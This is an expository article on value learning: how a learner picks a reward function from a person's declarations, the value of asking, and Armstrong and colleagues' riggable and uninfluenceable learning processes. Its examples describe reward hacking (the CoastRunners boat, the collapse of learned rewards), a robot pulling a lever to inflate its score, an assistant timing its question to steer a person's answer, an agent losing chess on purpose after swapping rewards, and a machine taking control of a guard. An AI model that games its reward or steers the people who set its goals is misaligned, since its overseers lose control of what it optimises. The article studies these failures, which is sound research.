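# Learning a Person's Values from Declarations, in One Environment and in Many

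## Agents, environments and reward functions

Value learning is the problem of building a machine that finds out what a person values and acts on it. The problem arises because nobody has managed to write down most of what people value in a form a machine could use. In the classical setup, the machine starts with several candidate *reward functions*, each a possible account of the person's values, and a statement by the person, called a *declaration*, determines which one it should maximise. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey as the first formal treatment of the wider problem of making machines behave as their users intend.

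The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine, called an agent, can learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. An agent that must also find out which reward function to maximise is a *learner*. The example throughout is a household assistant, a robot that cooks and tidies for a woman named Ruth.

### The learner and its environment

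On each turn, the assistant performs an *action*, such as lighting a hob, washing a pan or asking Ruth a question, and then receives an *observation*, such as a camera image, a temperature reading or Ruth's reply. The sequence of actions and observations so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂…, is the *history*. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) fixes the number of turns in advance and calls a history of full length a complete history. For the assistant, one episode is one evening, so a complete history runs from Ruth's arrival home until bedtime.

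A *policy*, π for short, is a rule that gives the probabilities of the learner's next action after each history. "If the rice boils over, turn down the hob" is a fragment of a policy; a whole policy covers every history that could come up. The *environment*, μ, is the matching rule for the other side: it gives the probability of each next observation, after each history and action. Multiplying the two, turn by turn, yields the probability of any history:

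P(h | π, μ) = P(a₁ | π) · P(o₁ | a₁, μ) · P(a₂ | a₁o₁, π) · P(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂, μ) · …

The learner chooses π but not μ. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including its own motors and sensors. By that rule, Ruth is part of the assistant's environment. The assistant's observations include both her statements and the smoke from the pan.

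Textbooks often replace the history with a *state*, a description of the present situation complete enough that knowing earlier events would not improve predictions of what comes next.

### How a reward function ranks policies

A reward function gives a number to each state or history, higher meaning better. Suppose that Ruth's, for one evening, gives 10 for a good risotto, −5 for a burnt one, 4 for soup, and 2 for a kitchen that is clean by bedtime. Risotto takes up the whole evening and leaves no time for cleaning. Soup leaves plenty. On Ruth's hob a risotto succeeds eight times in ten. The expected total reward of a policy is the sum of rewards along each history that could result, averaged with the probabilities of those histories:

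- cook risotto: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7
- heat soup, then clean: 4 + 2 = 6

So risotto ranks above soup. Every other policy gets a number in the same way, and the numbers put all policies in one order, ties included. (Over long or endless episodes researchers usually discount later rewards; for one evening a plain sum will do.)

The sizes of the numbers mean little by themselves. Doubling all of Ruth's rewards would change the totals to 14 and 12 but leave the choice of dinner the same. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to express.

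Sutton and Barto also recommend that reward convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program should earn reward only for winning, because if it also earned reward for capturing pieces, it might find a way to take them and lose the game. For the same reason, Ruth's reward function contains nothing about stirring.

### Preferences, utility and long-run value

A *preference* is a comparison, A over B. For example, Ruth prefers a good risotto to soup. This does not tell us how strong her preference is, or whether she would risk a burnt dinner for the risotto. To find that out, someone has to ask her about gambles. Suppose she is indifferent between soup for certain and a risotto that succeeds with probability 11/15 (about 73 percent) and burns otherwise. If we assign 10 to the good risotto and −5 to the burnt one, the value of the soup must be 11/15 × 10 + 4/15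 × (−5) = 6.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned this procedure into a theorem, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate for histories. It puts four conditions on a person's preferences between gambles:

- She can compare any two of them, if only to declare herself indifferent.
- Her preferences never run in a circle.
- Mixing the same third outcome into both sides, with the same probability, never changes a comparison.
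- For any three gambles in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

If and only if all four conditions hold, there is a *utility function* over histories whose expected value orders the gambles as she does. It is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. The conditions are open to dispute. Bowling and colleagues point out that having no preference at all differs from being indifferent, and mention justice and mercy as virtues that some philosophers think nobody can compare.

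Bowling and colleagues convert utility over whole histories into a reward for each step by taking the utility of the history with that step added and subtracting the utility of the history without it. This reward may depend on everything that happened before the step. For example, pasta is worth less to Ruth if she had pasta yesterday. To make the reward depend only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, adding the same event to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of Ruth's preference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on the event.

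A reward function that ignores earlier choices cannot express some ordinary wishes. Suppose Ruth wants the assistant to use the same chopping board for meat at lunch and dinner, but doesn't mind whether it is red or blue, and the state records only which meal it is. Using red at both meals must earn more in total than red then blue, so red must earn more than blue at dinner. But using blue at both meals must also earn more than blue then red, which requires the opposite. No reward function can meet both requirements. As Abel and Ho recount, David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some divisions of policies into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the latest state.

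The designer can solve this problem either by enlarging the state to record the lunchtime board or by letting the reward function take complete histories, which is how Armstrong and colleagues define it. Under this definition, a reward function is the same kind of object as a utility function over histories. The two are equivalent in general for episodes of finite length, according to *Utility versus Reward function*. The equivalence can fail when the episode never ends.

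The *long-run value* of a state is something else again. It is the total reward that a learner can expect from that state onwards, for a fixed policy in a fixed environment. Take the moment when the rice has just gone into the pan. Nobody has eaten anything, so the reward at that moment is zero, but its long-run value in Ruth's kitchen is 7. Sutton and Barto, in their book's *Introduction*, liken reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how things stand. (People who report what they want easily mix the two, as Ruth would if she called rice in the pan a good thing in itself.)

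Suppose the assistant moves to the kitchen of Ruth's sister, where the hob heats unevenly and a risotto succeeds only six times in ten. The same moment is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, so soup, still at 6, becomes the better plan. Ruth's reward function has not changed. Long-run value always depends on the environment, even though reward need not. Bowling and colleagues build this distinction into their definitions by stating goals as preferences over histories, without mentioning the environment. The environment then limits which histories can happen.

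### Environments and domains

A *domain* is an area of life with its own concepts, such as cooking, health or money, and it usually contains many environments. Ruth's kitchen and her sister's are two environments in one domain. "Burnt", "soup" and "clean by bedtime" apply in both, so one reward function can work in both, even though it leads to different dinners in each.

A kitchen and a hospital belong to different domains. Risotto has no counterpart on a ward, and Ruth's four numbers leave out much of what matters there, such as a dose or a patient's wish to go home. Even words that apply in both domains, such as "clean", change meaning, since a worktop clean enough for pastry is not clean enough for surgery. The border between domains is a matter of judgement, because a hospital can contain a kitchen, whereas two environments differ whenever their probabilities do.

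A learner rarely knows for certain which environment it is in. It can hold a probability for each candidate and revise these by Bayes' rule: multiply the probability of each candidate by the probability that it gave to the new observation, then rescale so that the results sum to one. Suppose the assistant arrives in a third kitchen and gives probability 0.25 to an uneven hob like the sister's and 0.75 to a good one like Ruth's. It cooks risotto and burns it. Then:

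P(uneven | burnt) = (0.25 × 0.4) / (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40

That is enough to make soup the better choice. Before the accident, the risotto had a 0.75 chance of being good and an expected reward of 6.25, just above that of soup. Afterwards, the chance is 0.72 and the expected reward is 5.8, just below that of soup.

The same arithmetic works when the candidates are reward functions and the observation is something Ruth states. We then need the probability that she would make that statement under each candidate, in place of the 0.4 and the 0.2 above. We can measure how often a hob burns a risotto by cooking many of them, but it is much less clear how to measure how often Ruth's statements match what she values.

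### Why researchers began to learn rewards

For some tasks a person can write the reward function directly. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for everything else. Leike and colleagues observe that real tasks do not come with a reward function, and the user often has only an implicit understanding of the objective. Ruth's four numbers leave out the price of saffron, the smoke alarm and the cat. Sometimes designers cannot measure what they want. The textbook *Foundations of computational agents* mentions teacher effectiveness, which designers have to infer from something observable, such as student ratings. An agent that maximises the ratings might not produce better teaching.

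In such cases designers write a proxy, a simpler function that they hope will do. The best-known failure of a proxy comes from CoastRunners, a computer game about boat racing. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions* reports that the researchers who trained an agent on the game assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon, where it circled and hit the same targets each time they reappeared, while the boat crashed, caught fire and travelled in the wrong direction. The agent never finished the course, but it maximised its reward correctly, and its scores were about 20 percent higher than those of human players, according to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025). DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as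 a reward that was meant to help the agent reach the goal but ended up changing which policy was best.

One boat in one game is little evidence of how common such failures are, but *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats them more generally. It calls a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic (true reward 1) to cleaning both other rooms (true reward 2).

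The two-room proxy is no longer harmless if the robot can act at random. It then ranks a half chance of a clean attic above a guaranteed clean kitchen, while the true reward ranks them the other way round. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all randomised policies are available, a proxy is safe in their sense only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions is constant.

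This standard is strict, since any reversed pair of policies counts, however unlikely a learner is to move from one to the other. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Many proxies that fail the strict standard could meet this one.

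According to Armstrong and colleagues, people usually fix a bad proxy by watching the agent misbehave, adding a clause to the reward function and trying again. Each repair comes only after a failure, which is more tolerable in a boat game than on a hospital ward. Researchers have therefore turned to learning the reward function from people, through their answers, their demonstrations or their comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. Leike and colleagues base this approach on the assumptions that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, people find it easier to judge an outcome than to produce it. Ruth, for example, can tell a good risotto from a bad one without being able to cook risotto herself. Developers of language models rely on something similar when they use human judgements as what *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls "an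 indirect metric for the target reward".

A learned reward function is still a proxy. Van Roy judges that learning a reward function often works better than writing one by hand, but remains open to the same kind of exploitation. Leike and colleagues show an experiment on Atari games in which researchers stopped updating a learned reward function and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's reward under the learned function kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards may serve better as an aid in training a policy than as a specification to maximise, though they concede that their strict definition weakens this conclusion.

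An agent that learns a reward function can keep asking questions, which a finished, hand-written function does not allow. Van Roy retells the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and remarks that it might have ended well if the genie had asked whether he meant food too.

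## How a declaration selects the reward function

A question helps a learner only if the answer changes what the learner does afterwards. The classical setup does this in five steps. Suppose Ruth wants one job done this evening, either cooking or washing, and the assistant has time for only one.

1. The designer supplies a set of candidate reward functions. R_cook pays 1 for a cooked dinner, R_wash pays 1 for clean laundry, and each pays 0 for the other job.
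2. The designer also supplies a *prior*, which is a probability for each candidate before any evidence comes in. Here each gets ½.
3. The assistant may ask Ruth which job she wants, which elicits a declaration. Asking costs 0.1 under both reward functions, because it interrupts her.
4. Her answer updates the probabilities. If she answers "cooking", the probability of R_cook rises to 1 and that of R_wash falls to 0.
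5. The assistant does the job that promises the most reward under the updated probabilities, which is now cooking.

Whether the assistant asks depends on how the designer combines the probabilities with the rewards, since nothing in this list makes it ask. One natural way of combining them produces an assistant that never asks.

### Dewey's value learner

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) objects to reinforcement learning as a way of building very capable machines, because such a machine has the goal of maximising its expected rewards, which people do not share. He proposes instead a *value learner*, which can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided that its designers give it "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". The designers therefore have to build in the assumption that Ruth's answers bear on what the machine should do,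 since it does not discover this for itself.

Dewey's learner holds a pool of utility functions and a rule that gives each of them a probability after any history. To choose an action, as *Value learners & wireheading* explains, it goes through every possible future history and weighs two things: how likely the action makes that history, and how probable each utility function would be if that history came about. In symbols, it picks the action a that maximises

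Σ_h P(h | history so far, a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

The inner sum scores one possible evening, h, by averaging the values that the candidate utility functions assign to it. The outer sum averages these scores over possible evenings. The probability of each utility function depends on how the evening h would turn out, including answers the learner has not yet heard.

No machine could carry out this calculation in full. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations on each of twenty turns, there are 10⁴⁰ possible histories. The formula is better read as a definition of what an ideal learner would do, which a practical learner has to estimate. Armstrong (2015) notes in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that a practical learner need not store the candidate utility functions individually, as long as it can estimate their weighted sum.

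### The learning process and its value formula

Armstrong and colleagues call the rule about evidence a *learning process*, ρ. It assigns to each complete history h a probability for each reward function, P(R | h, ρ). They argue that anything people would informally call a way of learning a reward function must at least produce these probabilities. The definition is broad enough to include a rule that chooses cooking whenever it rains.

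With ξ as the learner's prior over environments, the value of a policy π at the start of the evening is

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

This is Dewey's calculation with a whole policy in place of a single action. Ruth is part of the environment, so the assistant considers two environments, one in which she answers "cooking" if it asks and one in which she answers "washing". The prior ξ gives each environment probability ½. If the assistant asks, the process ρ puts all the weight on the reward function for the job she names. If it never asks, ρ puts ½ on each reward function, which Armstrong and colleagues call the most obvious default.

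The number ½ appears twice, as the chance of each answer and as the weight on each reward function when there is no answer. The two values are equal in this example, but the formula doesn't require them to be. The next section covers the problems that arise when a learner can predict or steer the answer.

When Ruth's answer settles the matter, the inner sum takes a simple form:

R^ρ(h) = I_cook(h) · R_cook(h) + I_wash(h) · R_wash(h)

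I_cook is an *indicator*, a quantity that equals 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. Here the statement is "in history h, Ruth answers 'cooking'". I_wash does the same for "washing". The declaration therefore turns one reward function on and the other off. *Learning values versus indifference* uses indicators such as "the human answers Cake" to set up a choice between two utility functions in the same way. On an evening without an answer, both indicators are 0, so the designer has to add the default of ½ each by hand.

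The table below gives R^ρ for every way the evening could go. Its last column shows the score the same evening would get if the weights stayed at ½ whatever Ruth answered.

| Complete history | Weight on R_cook | Weight on R_wash | R^ρ | Score with weights fixed at ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook without asking | ½ | ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wash without asking | ½ | ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask, hear "cooking", cook | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
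| Ask, hear "cooking", wash | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ask, hear "washing", wash | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Ask, hear "washing", cook | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

R^ρ is an ordinary reward function over complete histories, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that the value of a policy is its expected R^ρ. The assistant therefore maximises one fixed function all evening, which rewards cooking after Ruth says "cooking" and washing after she says "washing". Her declaration determines which part of that function counts, but it doesn't give the assistant a new goal. *Value learners & wireheading* likewise concludes about Dewey's formula that making the utility function depend on the history of interaction "just gives you back a utility function".

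### To ask or to guess

If the assistant guesses, its expected reward is 0.5, whichever job it picks. It asks instead, because asking and then doing what Ruth wants earns 0.9 whatever she answers.

Decision theorists call this kind of difference the *value of information*. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the best expected outcome after hearing the answer minus the best expected outcome without it. For Ruth's assistant, that is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Asking subtracts 0.1, which leaves a gain of 0.4.

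The gain from asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If it gives cooking a probability p of at least ½, guessing earns p on average, while asking still earns 0.9, so it should ask whenever p is below 0.9. If Ruth wants cooking on 19 Mondays out of 20, the assistant will cook every Monday without asking and be wrong one Monday in twenty. This is the correct policy by the assistant's own calculation, although Ruth might mind the mistakes more than it assumes.

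*Learning values versus indifference* illustrates the general pattern by graphing expected utility against the learner's probability for one of the two utility functions. A straight line shows the learner's expected utility if someone told it the right function at once. Without that information, its expected utility follows a curve that dips below the line, and the gap between them is the most that learning could add. Such a learner therefore has a reason to keep its learning process working.

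*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) recounts a theorem that supports the example. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good showed that free information cannot lower expected utility, because someone who has heard an answer can still do whatever they would have done without it. The theorem also requires that the facts in question not depend on what the decision-maker does.

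Good's theorem concerns facts about the world, and it applies to the assistant because the assistant treats which reward function is right as one of those facts. London and Mohseni extend the result to people who are unclear about their own values. They model reflection as splitting a coarse option into finer ones. Ruth might value "cooking" at 1 because she is vaguely averaging a risotto worth 1.4 to her and a soup worth 0.6. If the assistant's question prompts her to tell the two apart, she can ask for the risotto and gain 0.4. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, this refinement has positive expected value for a person who does not expect it to shift her valuations in any particular direction. The assistant's calculation omits this benefit because both of its candidate reward functions treat all dinners alike.

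### Why the weights must come from the complete history

Suppose a designer changes the assistant so that it compares plans using the probabilities it holds now. It still updates its probabilities when Ruth answers and acts on the updated ones.

The last column of the table shows the result. The assistant foresees that Ruth may answer "cooking" and that it will then cook. Its present beliefs give cooking only an even chance of being what she wants, so it scores that evening at ½ × 0.9 + ½ × (−0.1) = 0.4. The evening on which she answers "washing" also scores 0.4. Guessing scores 0.5, so the assistant never asks. Asking would have let it serve Ruth well, but its way of scoring plans doesn't count that benefit.

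*Value learners & wireheading* gives a similar example, in which a drone must deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. The drone can pay a small fee to find out which. But it judges the destinations by its current mixture of the two goals, under which neither is better, so it has no reason to pay.

Lowering the penalty for asking Ruth what she wants does not give the assistant a reason to ask. With its weights fixed, the assistant judges every plan by the same mixture, ½R_cook + ½R_wash, and her answer carries no information about that mixture. (The assistant might still ask whether the hob works, since that affects how much cooking will achieve.) With no penalty, asking about her wishes adds nothing, and any penalty is enough to deter the assistant. Even without a penalty, asking can have negative value if the answer would lead the assistant to do something that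 the mixture ranks lower.

That happens in the "cake or death" problem, which is named after an Eddie Izzard sketch and appears in the blog post *Cake, or death!* and in Armstrong's 2015 paper. An agent assigns equal probability to two utility functions. One gives it 1 for each cake it bakes for someone, and the other gives it 1 for each death it causes. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which function is right without losing any utility. The agent knows that it will follow the answer.

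If the agent judges by its present beliefs, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking leads to each outcome half the time, so it is worth (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1. Without asking, the agent can choose the three deaths directly, which is worth 1.5, so it does not ask.

If the weights instead come from the resulting world, a cake baked after the answer "cake" is worth 1, and three deaths after the answer "death" are worth 3. Asking is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and acting at once is worth 1.5, so the agent asks.

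Armstrong calls the first calculation the *naive cake or death problem*, and defines it as using present values to assess the actions of a future self that will have different values. His formula weights each utility function by the probability that it is correct given the whole world that comes about, including the programmer's answer. He traces the problem to replacing that weight with the probability that the function is correct given only the evidence so far and the action under consideration. The two expressions look alike, and he warns that designers can swap them without noticing. He also remarks that Dewey's paper mixes the two approaches, since it does not separate worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. This makes no difference for a declaration that the learner actually hears, because the answer is part of the history.

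The history must also be complete. Suppose the assistant cooks without asking, and Ruth says afterwards that she had wanted the laundry done. With weights from the complete history, the dinner earns no reward, whereas with the weights from when the assistant cooked, it would still earn 0.5 despite her remark. Using the complete history applies her latest declaration to the whole evening. This makes sense if she wanted clean laundry all along but hadn't said so, and less sense if she changed her mind later.

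### Asking in practice

Language models have made it possible to try the ask-or-guess calculation on ordinary requests. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) follows the five steps closely. A language model proposes a few things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer under each hypothesis, works out the best action after each answer, and asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting at once. The full calculation is intractable, so the method looks only one question ahead.

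On a test of household planning, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for an assistant trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did around 6 percent better than an assistant that always asked. More information would not make an ideal learner do worse, so the assistant that always asked presumably made poorer use of the answers.

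Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also criticise the common practice of asking whatever question most reduces uncertainty, because some uncertainty makes no difference to what the assistant should do. M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood probably matters more, however little the assistant knows about the food.

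Sometimes acting first is better than asking. Suppose Ruth can stop the assistant when it starts the wrong job, and it can then do the right one at a loss of d for the wasted work. Guessing then earns an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − d), or 1 − d/2, which beats the 0.9 from asking whenever d is below 0.2. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, where users could correct a wrong answer, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues often answered without asking for the same reason. Language models that reasoned without this calculation adapted less well, and generally asked fewer questions at higher reasoning effort.

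M R and colleagues trained a language model to ask better questions instead of calculating the value of each one. They started from very detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model questioned a simulated user who had the full description, and earned a reward equal to the share of hidden details it recovered. The researchers then tested the trained model in a preregistered study of 76 people over 456 sessions. People came significantly closer to a reference image with the trained model than with the untrained one, and they needed fewer questions and less time.

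All these experiments fixed the right answer in advance, as a hidden intent or a reference image. They show that machines can choose questions well when there is a definite answer and someone knows it. None of them tested whether people's values are definite, or whether people know their own values.

### What the setup assumes

The arithmetic works only if the true reward function is among the candidates. Armstrong requires the weights to form a probability distribution over the candidate set in every world, so they always sum to one. If Ruth wants the assistant to leave the housework and sit with her mother, the probabilities of cooking and washing still sum to one, and no weighting can represent the reply "neither". A designer can enlarge the set, but then a one-word answer is no longer enough to identify the reward function. With a thousand candidates, it takes ten yes-or-no questions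 to be certain of identifying one, because each answer is guaranteed to rule out only half of those that remain.

The answer also has to be definitive. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. They stipulate that the parent always gives a definite answer and that this "completely resolves the question for the child". In Bayes' rule, this means that Ruth answers "cooking" with probability 1 if R_cook is right and probability 0 if R_wash is right. If she could be mistaken, the weights would lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the designer would have to specify how often she errs, a difficulty discussed in a later section.

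The method also assumes, less obviously, that the candidate reward functions share a common scale. Rescaling a reward function is harmless when the learner uses it alone, but in a weighted sum it can change the decision. Suppose the designer writes R_cook in units ten times larger, which divides every number in it by ten, including the penalty for asking. Asking is now worth ½ × 0.09 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.495, while washing without asking is worth 0.5. The assistant stops asking and does the laundry every evening, though Ruth's wishes haven't changed. *Cake, or death!* addresses this only by calling its utility functions "normalised", without saying how to normalise them.

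Finally, the assistant needs a way to identify asking and answering. I_cook equals 1 if Ruth answers "cooking", but the assistant receives only sounds and camera images, and it has to determine which of these count as her answer. A nod might count, but a voice on the radio should not, nor should Ruth telling a friend on the phone that she is cooking on Saturday. Armstrong and colleagues connect this to the *symbol grounding problem*, the problem of tying a symbol to what it stands for in the world. They observe that if a learning process consists of "asking a parent", someone has to define both "asking" and "parent", and they leave that task aside. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid part of it by assuming that messages are already sorted into requests, questions, answers and corrections. A language model can do much of this sorting without a written definition, but the choice of reward function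 then depends on how the model interprets its input.

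## What goes wrong when the learner can influence the answer

In the classical setup, Ruth's answer decides how the assistant scores the whole evening. An assistant that can affect her answer can therefore raise its score either by doing a job well or by getting her to give the answer under which its work counts for more. The value formula does not distinguish between the two. Armstrong and colleagues observe that when a machine learns its reward function while maximising it, the person's feedback becomes a target of optimisation.

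The problem is easiest to see in an example with no person in it.

### A robot that sets its own task

A household robot stands in the middle of a small house, with two uncooked pizzas in the room to the north and a splash of mud in the room to the south. It cooks the pizzas or washes away the mud by entering the room. The reward function R_cook gives ½ for each pizza cooked, and R_wash gives ½ for washing away the mud. Both subtract 0.05 for each turn the robot stays on, and the robot can switch itself off by walking into a wall.

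The house also has two levers. The one a step to the west selects R_wash, and the one two steps to the east selects R_cook. The last lever the robot touches determines the reward function for the whole episode. If it touches neither, each function gets a weight of ½.

| Plan | Reward under R_cook | Reward under R_wash | Robot's own count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, switch off | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
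| Cook, wash, switch off | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Cook, walk to the cooking lever, switch off | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The robot chooses the last plan, and no other plan scores higher by the robot's own scoring. But cooking the pizzas and then stopping would have been better under both R_cook and R_wash. The robot has already cooked the pizzas when it sets out for the lever, and the walk only changes how much they count.

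The problem gets worse if a designer tries to prevent it by scoring each job with whichever reward function is in force when the robot does it. The robot then changes its reward function to suit each job in turn. It visits the cooking lever, cooks, visits the washing lever and washes. It receives 1.5 in rewards and loses 0.45 over nine turns, for a total of 1.05.

If we replace the cooking lever with Ruth, who has already made up her mind and is equally likely to want either job, cooking first and then walking over to her is worth only ½ × 0.80 + ½ × (−0.20) = 0.30, because half the time she says she wanted the washing done. The robot does better by doing both jobs without asking. The walk was worth 0.80 with the lever only because the robot controlled the answer it would get.

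A person's answer is usually neither fully under the assistant's control nor fixed in advance. Ruth's assistant has time for one job and loses 0.1 by asking which she wants. When both jobs were worth 1, it had nothing to gain from influencing her answer. Suppose instead that cooking dinner is worth 2 and the other job is still worth 1. After lunch she is equally likely to give either answer, so asking then is worth ½ × 1.9 + ½ × 0.9 = 1.4. At six o'clock she is hungry and certain to say "cooking", so asking then is worth 1.9. The assistant therefore waits until six, which influences her answer without lying to her or changing the question.

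Armstrong and colleagues mention a cruder case, in which an algorithm is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. The algorithm earns reward when the user enters the correct password, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues make the problem precise by returning to the child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child takes one action, asking the mother (M) or the father (F), and hears one answer, "banker" (B) or "doctor" (D). The learning process ρ assigns probability 1 to the reward function R_B after "banker" and to R_D after "doctor". Banking is the easier career to do well in, so R_B gives a reward of 10 and R_D gives a reward of 1, whatever the child does.

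There are four possible environments, μ_BB, μ_BD, μ_DB and μ_DD, where the first letter is the answer the mother would give and the second is the father's. The child does not know which one it lives in and has a prior ξ over them.

The definitions use the average of the reward functions, weighted by the probabilities that ρ gives them after a complete history h:

e_ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R

A learning process is *unriggable* for the prior ξ if the learner cannot shift this average in expectation. Formally, for every history h_m so far, the sum

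Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) · e_ρ(h)

must be the same for every policy π. If it differs between policies, the process is *riggable*.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if it only uncovers facts about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives probabilities to the reward functions for each environment, such that after every complete history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

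Here the history matters only as evidence about μ, which determines the correct reward function. The learner can affect how much it learns about μ, but it cannot change μ, so every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

The child's process ρ can fall into any of the three classes, depending on the prior:

| Prior | Expected average after asking the mother | Expected average after asking the father | Class |
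|---|---|---|---|
| ξ₁: μ_BB and μ_DD, ½ each | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | uninfluenceable |
| ξ₂: all four environments, ¼ each | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | unriggable but influenceable |
| ξ₃: μ_BD for certain | R_B | R_D | riggable |

Under ξ₁ the parents agree on a career, and the child can learn which one by asking either parent. Under ξ₃ the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", so it picks its own career by choosing whom to ask.

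Under the prior ξ₂, neither parent is more likely than the other to say "banker", so the child cannot change the average by choosing whom to ask. But no rule η fits the child's conclusions. After the mother says "banker", the child is certain of R_B even though it cannot tell μ_BB from μ_BD, so η would have to give R_B probability 1 in μ_BD. After the father says "doctor", the child is certain of R_D even though it cannot tell μ_DD from μ_BD, so η would also have to give R_D probability 1 in μ_BD. These requirements contradict each other because, when the parents disagree, no fact determines which career is right until the child asks one of them.

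Unriggability derives from a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence, which *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates with a coin that selects one of two reward functions. The coin has been tossed, but the learner has not seen it. Looking will make the learner certain of one function, but the average of what it might believe afterwards is still half and half, as it was before. Turning the coin to heads by hand also looks on paper like a prior followed by an update, but it moves the average entirely to the function that heads selects.

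Intuition can be a poor guide to which processes pass this test. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a machine that must find out whether people want cake or death by asking one of two guards, one of whom always lies. Suppose it asks a guard at random and treats the answer as true. This is poor research but genuine learning, because the answer "cake" rules out both a truthful guard when people want death and a lying guard when people want cake. Now suppose the machine first investigates which guard is truthful, and commits to that guard's answer once it is 99 percent sure. This process is riggable. If the machine is 98 percent sure that a guard is truthful, that guard will probably say "cake", and death is easier to maximise, the machine does best to stop investigating or to take control of the guard before it reaches 99 percent.

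### Manipulation without rigging

A learner can misbehave even when it cannot change the average of the reward functions it might learn. *uninfluenceable agents* describes a learner that randomises its preferences as a substitute for learning when the real process is slow or incomplete. Suppose that the learning process of Ruth's assistant would accept a coin toss in place of her answer, with heads for cooking and tails for washing, and that the reward for either job is again 1. The assistant gets 0.9 if it asks her and, by its own count, 1 if it tosses the coin, but with the coin Ruth gets the job she wanted only half the time. The process is still unriggable, because the average is ½R_cook + ½R_wash whether the assistant asks or tosses the coin. To exclude such substitutes, *uninfluenceable agents* requires the result of learning to depend only on the state of the world at the start, which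 the learner cannot control.

Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which the learner reverses its goal. An agent is about to play chess, with its side decided by a coin toss. If it plays white, its reward is 1 when white wins. If it plays black, its reward is 1 when white does not win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without changing the sides. Each function has probability ½ whether it swaps or not, so the process is unriggable. But after swapping, an agent that plays white earns its reward when white does not win, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent wins half its games when it tries to win and loses 19 in 20 when it tries to lose, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.95.

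These examples make unriggability look much weaker than uninfluenceability. Mathematically the two are close. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process ρ with a prior ξ, there is another process ρ′, with its own set of environments and its own prior ξ′, such that:

- ξ′ gives every next observation the same probability as ξ does, after any history and action;
- ρ′ has the same average reward function as ρ after every complete history;
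- ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′.

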